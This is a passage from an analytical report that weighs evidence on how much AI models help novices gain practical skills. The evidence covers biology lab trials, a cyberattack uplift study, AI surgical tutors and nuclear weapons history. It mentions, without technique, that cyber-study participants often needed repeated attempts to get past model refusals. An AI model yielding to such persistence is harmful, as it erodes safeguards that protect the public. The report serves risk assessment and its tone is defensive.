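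More important, the comparison group had YouTube too. The trial therefore measured what models add to a large free library of demonstrations, and a beginner who has already watched an expert do the task several times has less to learn from a written explanation. In the internet group, people who made more YouTube searches tended to do better at cell culture (odds ratio 1.62, interval 0.99 to 2.67). In the group with models, the odds ratio was 1.08. This would fit with models partly replacing the videos, but the difference could easily be chance.

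### Why cell culture gained more than cloning

When planning the trial, its organisers assumed that models would raise success by about 5 percentage points at cell culture and 27 points at cloning. With models, success was actually 14 points higher at cell culture and 3 points lower at cloning. The assumption was reasonable on the usual view that AI supplies knowledge but cannot supply manual skill, since cloning requires more planning and cell culture requires more practice at the bench.

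The requirements of the tasks explain much of this. Cell culture follows a standard routine used in thousands of laboratories, and participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for it. An approximately correct explanation was enough to start with, and they could improve on the next attempt. Cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and pick the right fragments from the 17 on offer, along with the right reagents. The models frequently got these wrong. Plausible answers were no use, because participants had to produce two pieces of DNA that matched the reference exactly, apart from a few permitted variations.

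The UK AI Security Institute found the same weakness when it tested models on their own. Models released up to October 2025 could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid (a circular piece of DNA), for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. So the cloning result is probably due in large part to the models' own errors, and otherwise to the novices' inability to catch them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model gives better advice on the trial's tasks, which suggests that this limit may be temporary.

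Hong and colleagues also set a partial goal for each task. For cloning, it was one piece of DNA with at most ten errors, while full success required two pieces with none. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the last column is the share of people reaching the partial goal who went on to complete the task.

| Task | Group | Reached partial goal | Completed task | Share who went on |
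|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | With models | 58 | 53 | 91% |
| Cell culture | Internet only | 49 | 42 | 86% |
| Molecular cloning | With models | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | Internet only | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| RNA quantification | With models | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| RNA quantification | Internet only | 7 | 5 | 71% |

In cell culture, the group with models kept its lead to the end. In cloning and RNA quantification, more people with models reached the partial goal, but a smaller share of them went on to finish. Models may be good at getting people started but poor at helping with the exacting last part. Or they may have helped weaker participants, who would otherwise have dropped out earlier, reach the harder steps, where they then failed. The numbers are too small to choose between these explanations. Virus production is missing from the table because people could meet its final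 standard without meeting the partial one. In that task, the two groups were level at the partial goal, and the group with models was ahead at the end.

Micropipetting, the warm-up task, is further evidence that models can help with manual skill. Similar numbers in the two groups eventually succeeded, but the median number of attempts was five with models and eight without, and the median time was about two days instead of three. Measuring small volumes accurately depends mostly on handling an instrument correctly. The skill is also widely taught and easy to repeat, and learners in this trial got a measured result.

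These results suggest that AI helps most with steps that are well documented, tolerate an approximate first try and can be repeated. It helps least when the outcome depends on one exact choice that the novice cannot check independently. Whether the step is manual or mental seems to matter less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the interval for cloning is wide enough to include a gain as large as the one in cell culture.

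### Does using the model more help?

The Institute reported that heavier users succeeded more often in its own studies. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success, but their best estimate is in the same direction as the Institute's claim. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, so a person one standard deviation above the average would have nearly twice the odds of success of someone one standard deviation below it. The uncertainty is large, but these results don't justify their argument against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success.

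Task difficulty may help explain why the two findings differ. Hong and colleagues could test the link only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Cell culture may need only a few good explanations, after which more questions add little. The Institute describes its tasks as hard, and people doing hard tasks may keep running into new problems worth asking about.

The two teams may also have measured different things. Hong and colleagues counted tokens, which increase when a model writes longer answers, even if nobody reads them. The Institute refers to people who "interacted with the model more", which could mean more questions, more time or more images. A person who asks one precise question and acts on the answer would count as a light user on most of these measures.

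Heavy use can also be a sign of trouble. Somebody whose cells keep dying has plenty to ask, which would hide a real benefit in the trial's figures, while extra questions from people who are making progress would create an apparent benefit. Both effects may be present in both places. To separate them, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of AI use, or of training in using AI, and none of these studies did.

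### Which causes are specific to biology

The errors with DNA sequences are the clearest example of a cause specific to biology. A model can handle long DNA sequences badly and still explain a mechanical process well, so the cloning result alone predicts little about other trades. But the errors mattered because, as in any technical work, some choices had to be exactly right, and novices who could not check them depended on the model.

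The difficulties in judging advice and asking for it come from being a novice, and nothing in the evidence ties them to cells or DNA. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can rely too little on AI even when it outperforms them. But all their own tasks were in biology, as were the bench trials, so applying these findings to novices in other fields is an inference. It is one of the safer inferences here, because a beginner in any field by definition lacks the knowledge needed to spot a bad answer.

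Equipment features that a model makes up could cause trouble for a beginner in any workshop. How often this happens will depend on whether the model can find a published manual. Such manuals are usual for commercial laboratory instruments and less likely for equipment that an organisation built for its own use.

How well the comparison group does depends on the field. Biology and ordinary machining have many free demonstration videos, but work that governments keep secret has few. Where videos are scarce, beginners without models would do worse, which leaves more room for a model to help. But secrecy also leaves the model less to learn from, which pushes the risk ratio down. None of the studies shows which effect is larger.

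## When does a finding about one skill hold for another?

Some of the reasons novices gained little at the bench are specific to genetics, and others would probably affect a beginner in any trade. Telling them apart is a question of *external validity*, the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Researchers in medicine, education and economics face this question whenever they want to apply a trial's result in a new setting, and their methods help show what to compare before applying a biology result to metalwork.

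### What can differ between a study and a new case

A new case can differ from a study in its people, treatment, outcome or setting. This list goes back to Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist who wrote about evaluating teaching programmes.

Suppose a charity tests a phone app that teaches people to mend a punctured bicycle tyre. The volunteers are students using this year's version of the app in a warm workshop with a box of spare inner tubes, and they succeed if the tyre still holds air after an hour. A cycling club wants to know whether the app would help its members, who are older and handier than the students. They will use next year's version at the roadside with one spare tube, and they care whether the tyre lasts the ride home. Any of these differences could change how much the app helps, but it wouldn't matter if the club were in another town. Counting the differences is little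 use without some idea of how the app works.

The trial by Hong and colleagues and the Los Alamos pilot differ in all four respects, yet in both, people with models tended to need fewer attempts. A finding that recurs despite such differences is more likely to carry over to another skill than one that appeared only once, but the pilot was so small that it adds little evidence.

A feature that changes how many people succeed does not necessarily change uplift, the gain from using AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who scored higher on a reasoning test did better at cell culture. If models helped high and low scorers equally, a more able group would succeed more often but have the same uplift. To find out what changes uplift, researchers have to compare it between different kinds of people or tasks. That takes many more participants than measuring uplift once, and the biology trials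 were too small to measure even a single uplift precisely.

### Adjusting for a known difference

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) give a mathematical account of *transportability*, which they define as a licence to transfer a causal effect learned from experiments to a new population where researchers can only observe people. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations differ. They then use formal rules to determine whether they can work out the effect in the new population, and what data they would need. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim (2013) asks whether "commonalities override differences" between the two populations, and says earlier writing on external validity had offered only verbal guidelines.

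In the simplest case, the populations differ in one characteristic that researchers have measured, and the rule is a weighted average:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

In the bicycle example, y is a mended tyre, do(x) means giving people the app, and z is whether a person has used a tyre lever before. P stands for probabilities in the charity's trial and P\* for probabilities in the club. The formula weights the trial's success rate for each kind of person by how common that kind is in the club.

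Suppose that 20% of people who have never used a lever succeed without the app and 50% succeed with it. Among people who have used one, 80% succeed without the app and 85% with it. Beginners made up 80% of the trial, so the app raised overall success from 32% to 57%, a gain of 25 points. Only 30% of the club's members are beginners, so the formula gives a success rate of 62% without the app and 74.5% with it, a gain of 12.5 points. The risk ratio also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.2, although the app's effect within each group is the same.

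The same limit applies to the biology results. Among people with only the internet, 78% passed the micropipetting task, so even perfect assistance could not have produced a risk ratio above about 1.28. A task that 12% of people complete without AI leaves room for a far larger ratio. Multiplying a risk ratio from one skill by the success rate in another assumes that the ratio stays constant, and there is no general reason why it should.

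The calculation also requires that the trial included every kind of case that matters in the new population. The charity's volunteers all had plenty of spare tubes, so the trial provides no data on people with only one, and reweighting cannot make up for that. The biology trials have a similar gap. Every participant in the largest one could retry as often as time allowed, so its data cannot show how much models would help people who cannot retry.

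Pearl and Bareinboim's method uses observations of the new population, and no public data exist on novices who use AI for nuclear fabrication, so nobody can calculate an adjusted figure for uplift. The method is still useful because anyone who uses it to make the inference has to say which differences would change the effect of AI and whether the existing trials varied them.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

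Research on how people learn from experience suggests which differences to look for. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments, where feedback is plentiful, accurate and clearly linked to the action that caused it, from *wicked* ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His standard example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues with his hands and infected them in the process. Every new case seemed to confirm his skill, so he grew more confident without improving.

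Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, refine the idea by separating the setting where people learn something from the setting where they use it. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. In their example, a manager who hires only people with high test scores sees how well they perform at work, but cannot learn whether low scorers would have done just as well. She may also make mistakes if the pool of applicants changes without her noticing. They point out that observing a larger sample might not help when the mismatch is systematic.

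This applies to researchers who use biology trials to predict results in a metal shop, as well as to learners. If the two settings differ systematically, repeating the biology trial with a thousand people would give a more precise answer about biology but leave the prediction about metal nearly as uncertain as before. A learner who practises on a cheap material that tolerates mistakes and then moves to one that doesn't has the same difficulty.

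Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people drop an approach after an early bad result and so never discover that it would have worked. This is more likely when each failure uses up a large share of the available material. A beginner with enough material for ten attempts may try a method again after it fails, but one who has used up a third of his material may not.

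Their framework concerns judgements and predictions, so applying it to manual skill extends it. But they connect it to older research on the transfer of learning, including Edward Thorndike's 1903 theory that transfer depends on the "identical elements" two situations share. On that view, the more components another racquet sport shares with tennis, the faster a tennis player will learn it. Deciding whether findings from biology apply to nuclear fabrication would then mean comparing the components of the two kinds of work.

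### What people need in order to become skilled

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to explain why some professionals have reliable intuitions and others are merely confident. Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who made good decisions under pressure, but they agreed on the conditions for real skill. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is going on or what will happen next. People must also have a chance to learn those cues through "prolonged practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal".

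Fire officers and intensive-care nurses work in fairly regular environments and can learn to recognise signs of danger. People cannot learn to forecast share prices reliably, however long they practise, because public information hardly predicts them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters but poor performance among stockbrokers and intelligence analysts.

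One of their examples concerns tacit knowledge. Nurses in a neonatal unit could often detect a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then wrote a training programme for new nurses. The interviews had turned tacit knowledge into text, which a language model could pass on. Before that, a model could only have repeated the published signs, some of which were wrong for infants.

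Kahneman and Klein's conditions are why this report compares crafts by feedback speed, error cost and observability. The crafts differ little in regularity, because cells, metals and machine tools all behave predictably enough for an experienced person to learn from them. If anything, living cells are the least predictable of the three. The chance to learn varies more. Feedback speed and observability measure whether feedback is rapid and unequivocal, and error cost limits how much a learner can practise.

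A dangerous trade may also make its practitioners cautious. Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise, whereas people without skill do not know when they are wrong. The danger has this benefit only for those who survive their early mistakes with enough material left to continue, and only if the consequences are visible.

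They also find that most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices but bad at judging signs of fraud. If skill varies this much within one job, comparing biology as a whole with metallurgy as a whole is too coarse. A worker may master every other step of a task but fail to learn the one where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

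This theory doesn't predict how much AI will help, because an environment that meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions helps people learn with or without AI. Trials of AI coaching in other fields give some direct evidence.

### AI help with cyberattacks

The closest parallel to the biology trials is a study of computer hacking that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, randomly assigning half to work with AI tools and half without. The participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. The tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and several models from Anthropic and Google.

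The main outcome was completing an attack chain, a linked series of challenges that make up a whole operation. There were three chains, and most comparisons showed no statistically significant uplift. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and those with AI may differ from those without it despite random assignment. It would understate the gain in speed if AI enabled some slower people to finish, and overstate it if AI mainly helped people who were already quick.

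Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest uplift for novices in the first questions of each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in cloning, where the group with models led until the final step and then fell behind. In both trials, which were in unrelated fields, AI helped beginners get started more clearly than it helped them finish. The RAND trial was about the same size as the biology trial, so it too could have missed a moderate gain.

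The cyber result makes it harder to attribute the modest bench results to manual skill alone. Hacking is done on a computer, where a learner usually sees within seconds whether a command has worked, and a failed attempt in an exercise takes a few minutes. This is a good environment for learning by Kahneman and Klein's standards, and the model can do much of the work itself. Yet the gain in end-to-end completion was small or uncertain, whereas Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based biology questions. A plausible reason is that an attack chain, like a laboratory project, has many steps that must all succeed, while a written question requires one good answer.

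The trials also differed in how restricted the models were. Half of the people with AI in RAND's cyber study had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts to get help. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. The cyber study may therefore understate what unrestricted models of the same generation could have done, and part of its similarity to the biology result may be a coincidence.

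### AI tutors in simulated surgery

Surgery is a better test of manual skill, and researchers have run randomised trials of AI tutors in surgery since before chatbots became common. Two of these trials come from one centre at McGill University in Montreal, where medical students practised removing a brain tumour on a virtual-reality simulator whose instrument handles push back against the user's hands. A neural network trained on the performances of surgeons and students rated each participant's technique five times a second on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

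The earlier trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 70 students to three groups. One group received feedback from an AI tutor after each practice operation, based on measurements of bleeding, force and instrument movement. Another received remote coaching from senior trainee neurosurgeons, and the third received no feedback. By the end of practice, the AI group averaged 0.14, the coached group −0.62 and the group without feedback −0.56. The AI group also scored far higher than the other two on a longer and more realistic operation.

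Experts who did not know which training each student had received then rated recordings of the realistic operation. On their seven-point scale, the AI group averaged 4.63, the coached group 4.40 and the group without feedback 3.86, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The people, treatment and setting were the same in both comparisons, but changing the outcome measure turned a large advantage into an uncertain one. The tutor coached students on quantities close to those the scoring system measures, and the human coaches did not know what those quantities were. That may explain part of the gap, although students with the tutor also improved on several measures it had not taught.

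The second trial, *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025), tested how human teachers and AI measurements work together. It analysed 87 students in three groups. In all three, a computer detected errors, defined as straying from the expert benchmark by more than one standard deviation for more than a second. In the first group, the computer spoke the correction. In the second, a trainee neurosurgeon spoke the same words when the computer raised an alert. In the third, a trainee neurosurgeon saw the alert and gave whatever advice seemed best.

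After practice, the students did a realistic operation without help. Those whose teacher chose the advice freely averaged −0.14, compared with −0.32 for those who heard scripted advice from a person and −0.35 for those who heard it from the computer. Both differences, of about 0.2, were statistically significant, though one only barely. All three averages were on the novice side of the scale. Students given freely chosen advice also had the lowest bleeding risk, and they reported more frustration and mental effort than the computer-taught group.

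A single teacher taught everyone in the best group, so the result could reflect his ability as much as the method. The trial also cannot show how much the AI measurements helped the teacher, because no group had a human teacher without them. It supports the narrower claim that an attentive person who can see the learner's errors adds something that fixed advice does not, and a beginner working alone with a chatbot has no such person.

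Two reviews published in 2026 pool the wider evidence. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, could combine only four studies, with 268 participants. They found that AI tutoring raised experts' ratings of surgical skill by 0.20 points (interval 0.01 to 0.39). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low because it depends heavily on one study with a high risk of bias. AI tutoring also required more mental effort unrelated to the task. Similarly, the Los Alamos volunteers found that long answers slowed their work, though the systems were quite different.

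*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve randomised trials of clinical training with 546 participants. One of them is the 2022 McGill trial, so the reviews are not independent. For surgical and other invasive procedures, AI-assisted training raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations (interval 0.26 to 0.85). Systems that analysed images or video outperformed traditional teaching by 0.47 standard deviations, while language models showed no statistically significant difference.

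These trials cannot show that AI that can see teaches manual skills while AI that chats does not. The average gain across all the trials with skill scores was 0.80 standard deviations. Since the image-based systems averaged 0.47, the remaining trials must have averaged more than 0.80, and their results were not significant because they were few and inconsistent. The two trials that used a GPT model taught medical trainees to take a patient's history and to manage children's cases at the bedside. Neither focused mainly on manual skill, so the review contains no good test of a chatbot as a coach for manual work.

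The most important difference here is that the surgical tutors, unlike a chatbot, can observe the learner's errors directly. The McGill simulator records every instrument movement, so the AI detects a mistake within about a second and the learner can try again freely. These trials show what AI coaching can do when engineers have already made the learner's errors detectable, but not whether a general model would do as well with only the learner's description.

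### Judging a learner's work from a photograph

Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, tested how well three general models judge manual work from photographs. Five trainee eye surgeons each stitched a standard wound in pig tissue before and after a training course. An expert who did not know which photographs were taken before the course scored all ten on a written scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored them on the same scale.

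The expert's scores rose for every trainee, by 0.82 points on average. Gemini's scores rose by 0.77, but Claude's rose by only 0.21 and GPT-5.5's by only 0.19. Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the middle score of 3 to about 70% of the items, compared with 39% for the expert, which compressed most of the differences. They were also consistent, and Claude gave identical scores on three repeated requests for 91% of the items. A learner who checked the advice by asking again would usually have received the same answer, even if it was wrong.

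The models ranked the ten photographs in roughly the same order as the expert, so they could tell better stitching from worse to some extent. They mostly missed the size of the improvement, which a learner needs to know to judge whether a change in technique has worked. Some faults were also hard to see. Nearly all the items the models declined to score concerned whether the knot was secure, and the expert declined one for the same reason.

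This study had five trainees and ten photographs, so it can only suggest what to look for. Its one expert had helped write the scoring scale, and the models received no example images to calibrate their scores. But it tests observability directly, which none of the biology trials did. The model's judgement may not reflect even the differences that are visible in a photograph.

### Machining, welding and maintenance

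None of these studies covers the trades most like nuclear fabrication. Both reviews searched only for medical training, so they don't show whether anyone has run a randomised trial of AI coaching for machinists, welders or maintenance technicians. The surgical gains may not carry over to a workshop. Surgical simulators and machine shops both require steady hands, but the McGill results depended on sensors, expert benchmarks and free repetition. A trial in the trades would need to report whether its learners had these before anyone could compare its results with the wet-lab results.

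## What did nuclear programmes find hard to teach?

Nobody has published a trial of beginners learning to make weapon parts, but several governments have had to teach this work to people who had never done it. Sociologists and historians have reconstructed those efforts from interviews, memoirs and declassified papers. Their accounts have no comparison group, and the learners were mostly trained scientists and engineers. Still, the accounts describe what remained difficult for people who already had much of the written information, which is also what language models mainly learn from.

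### Can a weapon be uninvented?

Much of this literature starts from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). The two sociologists were answering the common view that humanity can never get rid of the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie reprinted the article with few changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

They claim that weapons work rests partly on tacit knowledge, which documents cannot fully convey and which people usually learn from each other through something like an apprenticeship. Such skills decay without practice and disappear if nobody passes them on. If every country stopped designing and making weapons for long enough (they suggest two generations), nobody with the skill would be left. Anyone who wanted weapons again would still have the diagrams and reports but would have to work out the rest afresh.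 They see no reason in principle why that should be easier than it was the first time. They compare this to the position of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools but cannot be sure that their technique is the original one.

The United States has had milder forms of the problem with Fogbank, a warhead material it struggled to make again after a gap, and with restarting production of plutonium cores, known as pits. Some disarmament scholars still accept the argument. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

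MacKenzie and Spinardi's most important premise for AI is that documents are not enough to teach these skills. They support it with accounts from weapons designers, the wartime history of Los Alamos and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, asking only about unclassified matters. The designers had the world's fastest computers and very detailed programs for simulating an explosion, but they said every program was an approximation. They decided which results to trust using judgment they had developed by working beside senior colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. One had tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Recruits with a background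 in the right physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

The article covers the people who made the parts in less detail, but that material is closer to fabrication skills. The quality of machining depended on the machinists, and computer-controlled tools had not entirely removed that dependence. For one manufacturing step, staff had tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye. One specialist quoted in the article wrote that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee that someone else could repeat the work, that plant workers learned to fill the gaps, and that specifying everything was "an infinite task". Much of what these workers knew could therefore probably be described, but there was too much of it to write down.

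Some of this testimony came from designers with a stake in the answer. In the early 1990s, their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so when they said that only testing could maintain their judgment, they were also defending their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem themselves, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend written methods. Nearly all the designers had also worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small deviations matter a great deal, so their experience may not apply to a cruder device. MacKenzie and Spinardi find this limitation harder to answer.

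### Programmes that had the plans

The history of how nuclear weapons spread is a better test because some countries started with detailed information from an earlier programme. If written information were enough, those countries should have finished quickly.

Los Alamos initially underestimated how much it still had to learn to build a bomb. By April 1943, its physicists had the basic idea, and the physicist Eugene Wigner had told a colleague that the rest would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first staffing plan, from 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but most of the unexpected work was in engineering and metallurgy rather than nuclear physics.

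The dates in this table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who treat them as approximate.

| Programme | What it had from an earlier programme | Work began | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | 1947 | 1952 |
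| France | No known design | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | General Soviet training, and a few papers that Soviet advisers left behind | about 1955 | 1964 |

The Soviet team took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British had more than twenty people who had worked on the American bomb. They could list its components, but no one had worked on every part, and knowing what a part should be like did not tell them how to make it. Their first plan for a research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, called for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Pakistan reportedly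 received a proven design from China and still needed several years.

These durations are poor measures of how hard it was to learn to make the weapon. Every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and people than the weapon did. The programmes differed in urgency and resources too. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the dates therefore cannot show how long the weapon work alone would have taken.

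The test results are mixed evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. Livermore, a second American laboratory founded in 1952, had access to the documents at Los Alamos, yet its first two tests failed. Inexperience may not have been the only cause, because Livermore had deliberately tried something different from what Los Alamos had done. The first tests of all the foreign programmes seem to have succeeded, including three by countries that had little or no contact with experienced designers. Those countries managed to re-create whatever they were missing, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the successes count against a strong version of their view.

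### How much does missing know-how matter?

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower" and thinks its main value is that it gives other governments time to act. Dennis wrote as a private citizen without access to classified material, and he relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for his nuclear cases, so his assessment rests on much the same evidence as theirs.

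A technique can come to require less tacit knowledge over time. In the early years of PCR, a method for copying DNA, a laboratory typically had one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies later standardised the method and built it into a machine, so users now need only learn the machine. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "black boxing" and use Iraq to ask whether it has made nuclear skills unnecessary. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialised equipment and software from Western companies. After about fifteen years of work, it still had no weapon when war interrupted the programme in 1991, and inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people. However, an Israeli air raid had also made its reactor useless in 1981, and experts disagree about how close the programme was to success.

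MacKenzie and Spinardi mention another explanation of the whole record. The physicists at Los Alamos may have lacked written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, rather than tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history suggests otherwise, but they concede that historians had not studied it with this distinction in mind. A language model could readily give a physicist the written knowledge of metallurgy, but it would help much less with what metallurgists had never written down. The two explanations therefore lead to opposite forecasts of how much AI would help, and the published histories do not settle which is right.

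An incident in Iran shows how difficult it can be to tell them apart. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers kept losing uranium enrichment equipment even though they had the materials and plenty of information. They eventually traced the losses to an everyday habit of the assembly workers that nobody had thought to warn them about. The missing knowledge was crucial, but once found, it could be stated in one sentence. The programme lost a number of machines and probably some weeks finding it by trial and error.

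Carrigan found that states that built nuclear weapons, or came close, nearly always used their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign civilian laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, but the exodus never happened. The pattern has exceptions, and Dennis cites reports from 2011 that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. Still, the pattern fits the view that people acquire much of this skill by working beside others. It also suggests that much of the skill, such as handling radioactive metal, is not specific to weapons and can be learned in a civilian plant.

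Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, thought the skill requirement was much lower. In the 1970s, he argued that a small group with illicit nuclear material could make a crude weapon using publicly available equipment and information. Edward Teller, who founded Livermore, dismissed the idea of doing this secretly in a garage as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which concluded that a terrorist group with the material could still succeed but would need people with detailed knowledge of several separate fields. It added that even operations described clearly in print were unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done them before.

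MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule out Taylor's route, because no one is known to have tried it. The size of the state programmes is weak evidence against it, since each country wanted a lasting arsenal and, having spent so much on the material, had no reason to make do with less skill.

### The Nth Country Experiment

From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a study for officials who wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could join the nuclear powers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory hired three physicists, D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden, who had recently completed their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The study tested whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could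 produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified sources.

The three began in a university library. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), a magazine account, describes how they ran tests by sending written descriptions through an intermediary to weapons designers whose names they did not know. The designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. After about three years of part-time work, the physicists submitted a design. A Livermore designer eventually told them that their device would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. A State Department notice published by the National Security Archive also described the design as workable.

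The public evidence for this verdict is incomplete because the government has released the summary report only with heavy deletions and still keeps the list of what the physicists read secret. Nobody built the device, so the claim that it would have worked is expert opinion, although these experts had unusually good grounds for it.

The experiment showed that a few capable people could obtain the know-how to design a bomb, but it did not test know-how for fabrication. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The physicists did only the design. Nautilus therefore goes too far in concluding from the experiment that nuclear material, and not know-how, limits a country's ambitions.

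The experiment is therefore comparable to the written tests in biology, especially the UK AI Security Institute's test of virus protocols. Unlike a small state, the physicists also got reliable feedback without the cost or practical difficulty of running experiments, because expert designers told them what the results would be.

The experiment differed from the biology tests in two important ways. Its participants had doctorates in physics, so they were not novices. It also had no comparison group, since it measured what people could do with a library rather than how much extra help would improve their work. If the verdict is right, trained physicists could already succeed at the paper stage sixty years ago, and AI could do little for them except save time. AI might help less qualified people more, but the experiment included none.

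### Judgment, manual skill and organisation

Writers on nuclear weapons use "tacit knowledge" to mean at least three things that a programme has to build up, and the biology trials measured some of them much more fully than others.

Judgment is the ability to decide whether something is good enough when no rule settles it. In the late 1980s, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon, asking whether a part with a nick or scratch was still acceptable. The biology trials could hardly have measured this ability. Hong and colleagues' participants had eight weeks, not five or ten years, and the organisers set the pass marks and tested the samples, so no participant had to decide whether an imperfect product was good enough. The nearest equivalent was choosing DNA fragments and reagents for the cloning task, but an expert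 could have looked up or worked out the right answer.

The biology trials were best at measuring manual skill, in tasks such as micropipetting and cell culture, but there is little nuclear scholarship on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed laboratory staff, including designers and computing specialists, so at least some of what they report about machinists is second-hand. They give training times for designers but none for machinists or metalworkers. Anyone who cites their article to show that nuclear fabrication is harder to teach than cell culture is therefore comparing years of learning to design with weeks of learning manual tasks.

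In the nuclear histories, much of the difficulty was organisation, which means getting many specialists to solve connected problems in the right order. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the problems at Los Alamos were so varied that no individual or small group could have solved them. The trial by Hong and colleagues excluded organisation by design, because participants worked alone in a stocked laboratory.

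A model that can answer questions about metallurgy, electronics and chemistry might give a small group some of the breadth of expertise it lacks. Neither the trials nor the histories can show whether it would, because each trial covered only one field and the programmes all began decades before such models existed.

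## How soon, and how clearly, does a learner see a mistake?

The Iranian engineers who kept losing enrichment equipment could see that their machines were failing, but they probably needed weeks to find out why. Any learner has to discover both that a mistake happened and what caused it. Feedback speed mostly concerns the first, while observability covers both. A task can make one easy to discover and the other hard.

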